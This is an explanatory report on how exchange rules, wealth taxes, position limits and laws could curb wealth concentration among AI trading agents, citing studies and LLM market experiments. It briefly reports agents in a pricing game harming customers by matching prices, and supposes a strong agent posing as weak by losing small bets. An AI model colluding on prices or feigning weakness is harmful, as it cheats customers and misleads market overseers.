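An exchange can instead delay some orders by a few thousandths of a second. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) reviews the research on these delays. In an experiment by Khapko and Zoican, participants invested 20% less in speed when dealers could cancel outdated offers without delay but everyone else had to wait. Delaying all orders equally had no effect on investment, since the fastest order still arrives first.

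Results from real exchanges are mostly good for the exchange with the delay:

- Eurex, a German exchange, began to delay orders that accept an existing offer in 2019. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that trading in French share options there became easier and cheaper.
- The betting exchange Betfair has delayed bets for more than a decade. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* reports that longer delays led to better prices and more betting.
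- The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay in 2015. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that dealers there earned more, but that costs rose for people trading across the Canadian market as a whole.

A later study of TSX Alpha by Anderson and others found a slight improvement across the market. The exchange changed its fees when it introduced the delay, so it is hard to attribute either result to the delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde consider the evidence on whole markets inconclusive.

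These studies measured trading costs, not how many firms shared the profits. A rule that only discouraged spending on speed could make the leading firms richer. In the earlier example of two rival firms, each would have earned £5 million instead of £2 million if neither had bought the faster connection. To reduce concentration, a rule also has to reduce the profits that firms compete for.

### Agents and data for everyone

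Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen is entitled to a useful agent, even if others have better ones. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments have a mixed record with digital services, and that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

A basic agent can help with tasks such as claiming benefits, but in the betting pool it would only slow its user's losses. After ten typical rounds against a rival with a 90% sensor, a person with a free 75% sensor would be behind by the earlier 11 to 1, instead of about 40 to 1 without it. That person would still do better to stay out of the pool.

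Sharing data reduces the advantage more directly, but it weakens the incentive to search, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model implies. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and earns its owner $50,000, spread evenly over 30 days, as long as nobody else has the result. If a rule forces the owner to publish after one day, the search earns less than $1,700, so nobody would do it. If the rule allows ten days, the search earns almost $17,000 and is still worthwhile.

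A government can also pay for the search itself and publish the result, as it does with weather forecasts. Taxpayers then bear the cost, and officials have to decide what is worth finding out.

Exchanges can strengthen the incentive to do research by delaying orders. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a model by Baldauf and Mollner in which fast programs detect an investor's orders and trade ahead of them, which makes research less profitable. In the model, a short delay on every order except cancellations protects the investor's profit.

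### Keeping strong and weak agents apart

Online games match players of similar ability, and a market could do the same. If agents with 90% sensors and agents with 75% sensors bet in separate pools, no agent would have an advantage over the others in its pool. However, prices in the weaker pool would be less accurate. A strong agent would also have a reason to pose as a weak one, for example by losing a few small bets before making a large one.

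The closest real example is a 2016 rule at Aquis, a European exchange, that stopped firms trading with their own money from accepting other traders' offers, though they could still make offers. A study by Qu, described by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 11% and dealers' losses to better-informed traders fell by 16%, with no harm to other exchanges.

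Aquis sorted firms by type, which is easier to check than ability. Separation could still harm the traders who remain on the same exchanges as the fast ones. A model by Brolley and Cimon predicts that when one exchange delays fast traders, they gather on its rivals and make trading there more expensive. But after Eurex introduced its delay, trading conditions improved on both Eurex and Euronext, a competing exchange.

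### Taxing wealth when everyone is equally skilled

Bouchaud (2015), in *On growth-optimal tax rates and the issue of wealth inequalities*, models people whose investments have the same average return but differ in luck. Each year the government takes a fixed percentage of everyone's wealth, invests it and pays some of its own wealth back to the population. The Gini coefficient then settles at approximately

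v / (4(J + φ) + v)

Here φ is the tax rate, J is the rate at which ordinary trade spreads wealth, and v is the variance of returns that is specific to each person. The table assumes that trade spreads no wealth (J = 0).

| Wealth tax per year | Gini if personal volatility is 10% | Gini if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.31 |

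A small tax prevents extreme inequality here because it only has to offset luck. The same is true in the yard-sale model, where, without a tax, one agent eventually wins everything through fair bets.

Bouchaud's more surprising result is that a wealth tax can increase long-run growth even if private investors earn more than the government. Moving money between two sectors with independent luck works like splitting it between two volatile shares. This raises growth only if the private sector's lead is below a threshold:

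(variance of public returns + variance of the luck that private investors share) / 2

Bouchaud suggests a volatility of 10% for private returns, with a fifth of the variance shared. If public returns are equally volatile, the best tax rate for growth is zero once private returns exceed public returns by more than just 0.6 percentage points a year. If the government is far better at investing, the best policy is to tax everything. The model is therefore little help in choosing a tax rate until someone measures the difference between private and public returns, as Bouchaud acknowledges.

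The best tax also depends on the model's other assumptions and on the goal. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) includes the cost of administering the tax in a similar model, and the best rate for growth depends on that cost. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) describes researchers who look for the tax that minimises inequality instead of the one that maximises growth.

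### Taxing a lasting advantage

Permanent differences in skill are much harder to offset. Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal (2025), in *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution*, give each agent its own average growth rate and redistribute the tax equally. Without luck, the fastest-growing agent in a large population ends up with this share of all wealth:

1 − tax rate / threshold

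Above the threshold, the fastest-growing agent's share is close to zero. If growth rates follow a normal distribution, the threshold is roughly the difference between that agent's growth rate and the average. The table assumes a difference of 10 percentage points a year.

| Wealth tax per year | Share of the fastest-growing agent | Growth of total wealth above the average agent's rate |
|---|---|---|
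| 0% | 100% | 10 points |
| 2% | 80% | 8 points |
| 5% | 50% | 5 points |
| 10% or more | close to 0% | close to 0 points |

The last column shows the cost of the tax. Total wealth grows more slowly because the tax moves money away from the agent that makes it grow fastest.

Luck lowers the threshold because even the best agent has bad years. In this example, a tax of 8% is enough when volatility is 20%, and about 3% is enough when volatility is 40%.

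Limiting concentration among AI agents that trade every day could require far higher taxes. An agent whose wealth grows 0.1% a day faster than the average would gain 0.365 a year on it in logarithmic terms. If luck played no part, the tax would have to take about 31% of all wealth each year to keep that agent from holding a large share. The agent's trades might move prices enough to end its lead sooner, as in Kyle's model. Its owner might also move the money to another country, which is why Bouchaud thinks a wealth tax would probably have to be global.

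### Limits on size

A position limit caps how much of an asset one trader may hold. In Kyle's example, the insider earned $5,000 by paying $105 each for 1,000 shares worth $110 each. If a rule limits the order to 500 shares and dealers respond to orders as before, the price rises only to $102.50 and the insider earns $3,750. Halving the order reduces the profit by only a quarter, and the price reflects half as much of the insider's information.

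The insider could also avoid the limit by using two agents that buy 500 shares each. A limit works only if the regulator adds up the purchases of all the agents that belong to the same principal.

Caps on market share have the same problem, and they can also stop the best provider from serving more customers. Sharp and colleagues note that caps on the power of agents could hold back innovation. A cap on a model company's share would also have to be defined in terms of customers, trades or money managed.

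### How the rules of trade divide the gains

The rules for setting prices can matter as much as who is trading. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, put language models into a small market with four buyers and four sellers. The buyers valued the product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept these values and the instructions about payoffs fixed and compared five sets of rules:

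- In a call market, everyone submits a price at once, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers set prices and buyers accept one or pass.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers set prices and sellers accept one or pass.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and accept an existing offer or make their own.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each make one proposal and trade if the two proposals overlap.

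| Rules | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | 2.55 | less than half |
| Posted-offer | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
| Posted-bid | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 2.42 | less than half |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | 1.91 | about half |

The side that set the prices gained much less than the other side. According to Chupilkin, agents often gave most of the gain away by making their offers attractive enough for someone to accept. Out of a possible gain of 120, buyers gained roughly 67 when sellers set the prices and 11 when buyers did. Changing who set the prices moved almost half of the possible gains from one side to the other, even though the agents and their payoffs stayed the same.

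The call market wasted the least, which is another argument for auctions among AI agents. But the best rules depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gains in the call market and 35% in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous double auction than in the call market.

All four models are old, and the experiment covered only one small market. Agents in each market also ran on the same model, so the results don't show which rules protect weak agents from strong ones. They suggest that whoever writes a market's rules, including a platform that competes with its own users, has power over the gains.

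### A tax in a working agent economy

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026. Its 22 agents, each running on a different language model, earn credits by contributing steps of reasoning and building on one another's steps. They made roughly 96,000 contributions over about nine days.

The Gini coefficient was 0.58 for the platform's activity score and 0.745 for the number of contributions, neither of which measures wealth. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 22 agents. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.72.

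The platform taxes the credits an agent earns each day. It takes 25% of the first 200 credits, 50% of the next 200 and 75% of anything above 400. An agent that earns 800 credits pays 450, but if its owner could split the work evenly among four agents, they would pay only 200 in total.

The tax also applied only to agents that wrote new contributions. Agents still gained activity score in full whenever others built on their older contributions. Lei and Lei mention a contribution that others had extended about 5,960 times and whose score was nearly as high. One agent had a score of 7,782 from eight contributions, while another had a score of 178 from 3,533 contributions.

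The four most active agents' share of the activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4% in six days. The platform had just lowered its top tax rate from 98% to 75%, so a tougher tax did not cause the fall. Two days after the tax cut, it also changed its rewards and the way some agents chose their actions, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Activity had spread from four agents to about ten, and the top ten of the 22 agents still had at least 92% of the score.

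Lei and Lei suggest the one-sided tax might explain this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the activity score isn't the income the platform taxed. One of the two researchers also created the platform.

A more reliable finding is that the published rules differed from the rules the program applied. The platform had announced a large bonus for building on deep lines of reasoning. Only 36 of the 354 contributions that met four known conditions received it, mostly because the program also required another agent to build on the new contribution. A regulator who read only the announcement would have misjudged who benefited.

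### When incentives work in jumps

Fines and taxes work only if agents respond to them. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested this with 20 agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions and could see the payoff for each. One reward peaked at position 12, and a separate bonus drew agents to position 0, where the experimenter wanted them. Agents also earned a little for staying close to others.

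Qian tried nine combinations of reward and bonus, with eight runs of each. Whenever the bonus exceeded the highest reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 and stayed there. When the highest reward was much larger than the bonus, they gathered at or near position 12. When the two were closer, runs with identical settings could end differently. With a bonus of 6 and a highest reward of 8.4, the agents ended up near the reward in seven runs and near the bonus in one.

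This differs from the gradual response that many models of regulation assume. Qian planned to test a formula for such a response, but the agents never spread out enough for the formula to apply, so the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted it.

Qian also reports that raising the bonus setting by 0.5 had no effect, while lowering the reward setting by 0.5 moved every group to position 0. That comparison is misleading because the first change added only 0.5 to the bonus, while the second cut the highest reward by 6, from 8.4 to 2.4. The second change was large enough that position 0 yielded more.

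We would also expect jumps from identical agents that see the same payoffs and choose the best one. If 100 owners faced different costs, with break-even points spread evenly between fines of $1 and $100, each extra dollar would change about one owner's behaviour. The experiment had no such differences, and it used only one model and no real money. It is most relevant to large groups of agents that share a model and a goal, where a fine might have no effect until it is large enough to change nearly every agent's behaviour at once.

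### What the law could detect in December 2026

None of the main laws targets the gradual concentration of wealth among AI agents, but some could reveal that many agents share an owner or a model.

| Law | Could it detect a shared owner? | Could it detect a shared model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Partly, from the number of users |
| California and New York AI safety laws | No | No |
| Competition law | Yes, in an investigation or merger review | Mainly if the model helps rivals coordinate |
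| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Yes, from records of clients | No |
| US position limits | Yes, for the futures they cover | Only if one person also controls the accounts |

The EU's AI Act regulates models and particular uses of AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not share trading. When the European Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it can consider how many people and businesses use the model. The Commission could learn from this that many agents depend on one supplier, but not how much money those agents manage.

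California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws are about catastrophic harm, so a slow shift of wealth towards a few trading agents would not trigger them.

Competition authorities can count all of a company's agents together, and can block a merger or act against abuse of a dominant position. A large market share alone is usually legal, and so is matching prices without an agreement, even though the agents in Anthropic's pricing game harmed customers by matching prices. Since January 2026, California has specifically banned the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrict competition. It is less clear how this ban applies to sellers that happen to use the same general-purpose language model.

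EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, keep records and report trades. The reports identify the client and can identify the firm's algorithm, but not the language model it runs on. US position limits on commodity futures are closer to what a cap on agents would need, because regulators add up the positions in accounts under common ownership or control.

Access to websites is a separate legal question. Pattison and colleagues explain that US platforms can ban automated access in their terms of service and sue those who evade the ban, even when an agent acts for a legitimate customer. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms. Their proposal would let small owners search more widely, but websites would have to handle more automated traffic.

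### What regulators would have to measure

Regulators would first have to measure market share by agent, by owner and by model. Suppose ten agents each make a tenth of all trades. Five owners have two agents each, and seven agents run on one model while three run on another. The largest share is then 10% by agent, 20% by owner and 70% by model.

| Counted by | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
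| Agent | 10% | 0.10 |
| Owner | 20% | 0.20 |
| Model | 70% | 0.58 |

US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated. By that standard, this market is highly concentrated when counted by owner or model, but not when counted by agent. Pattison and colleagues' proposal that agents disclose their purpose and who authorised them would help regulators count owners. Regulators would also need to know each agent's model, and whether agents on the same model tend to trade in the same direction.

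Regulators can't tell from trades alone who is getting richer. They would need to know each owner's profits after paying for data, computing and connections. They would also have to follow the same owners over time, because the share held by the top owners can stay stable while the owners in that group change.

To find out whether better agents cause the differences, Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and paid agents on the same tasks and in direct competition. They also suggest tracking who uses agents by income and region. A regulator could also randomly give some volunteers a better agent, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, and follow their accounts for a year.
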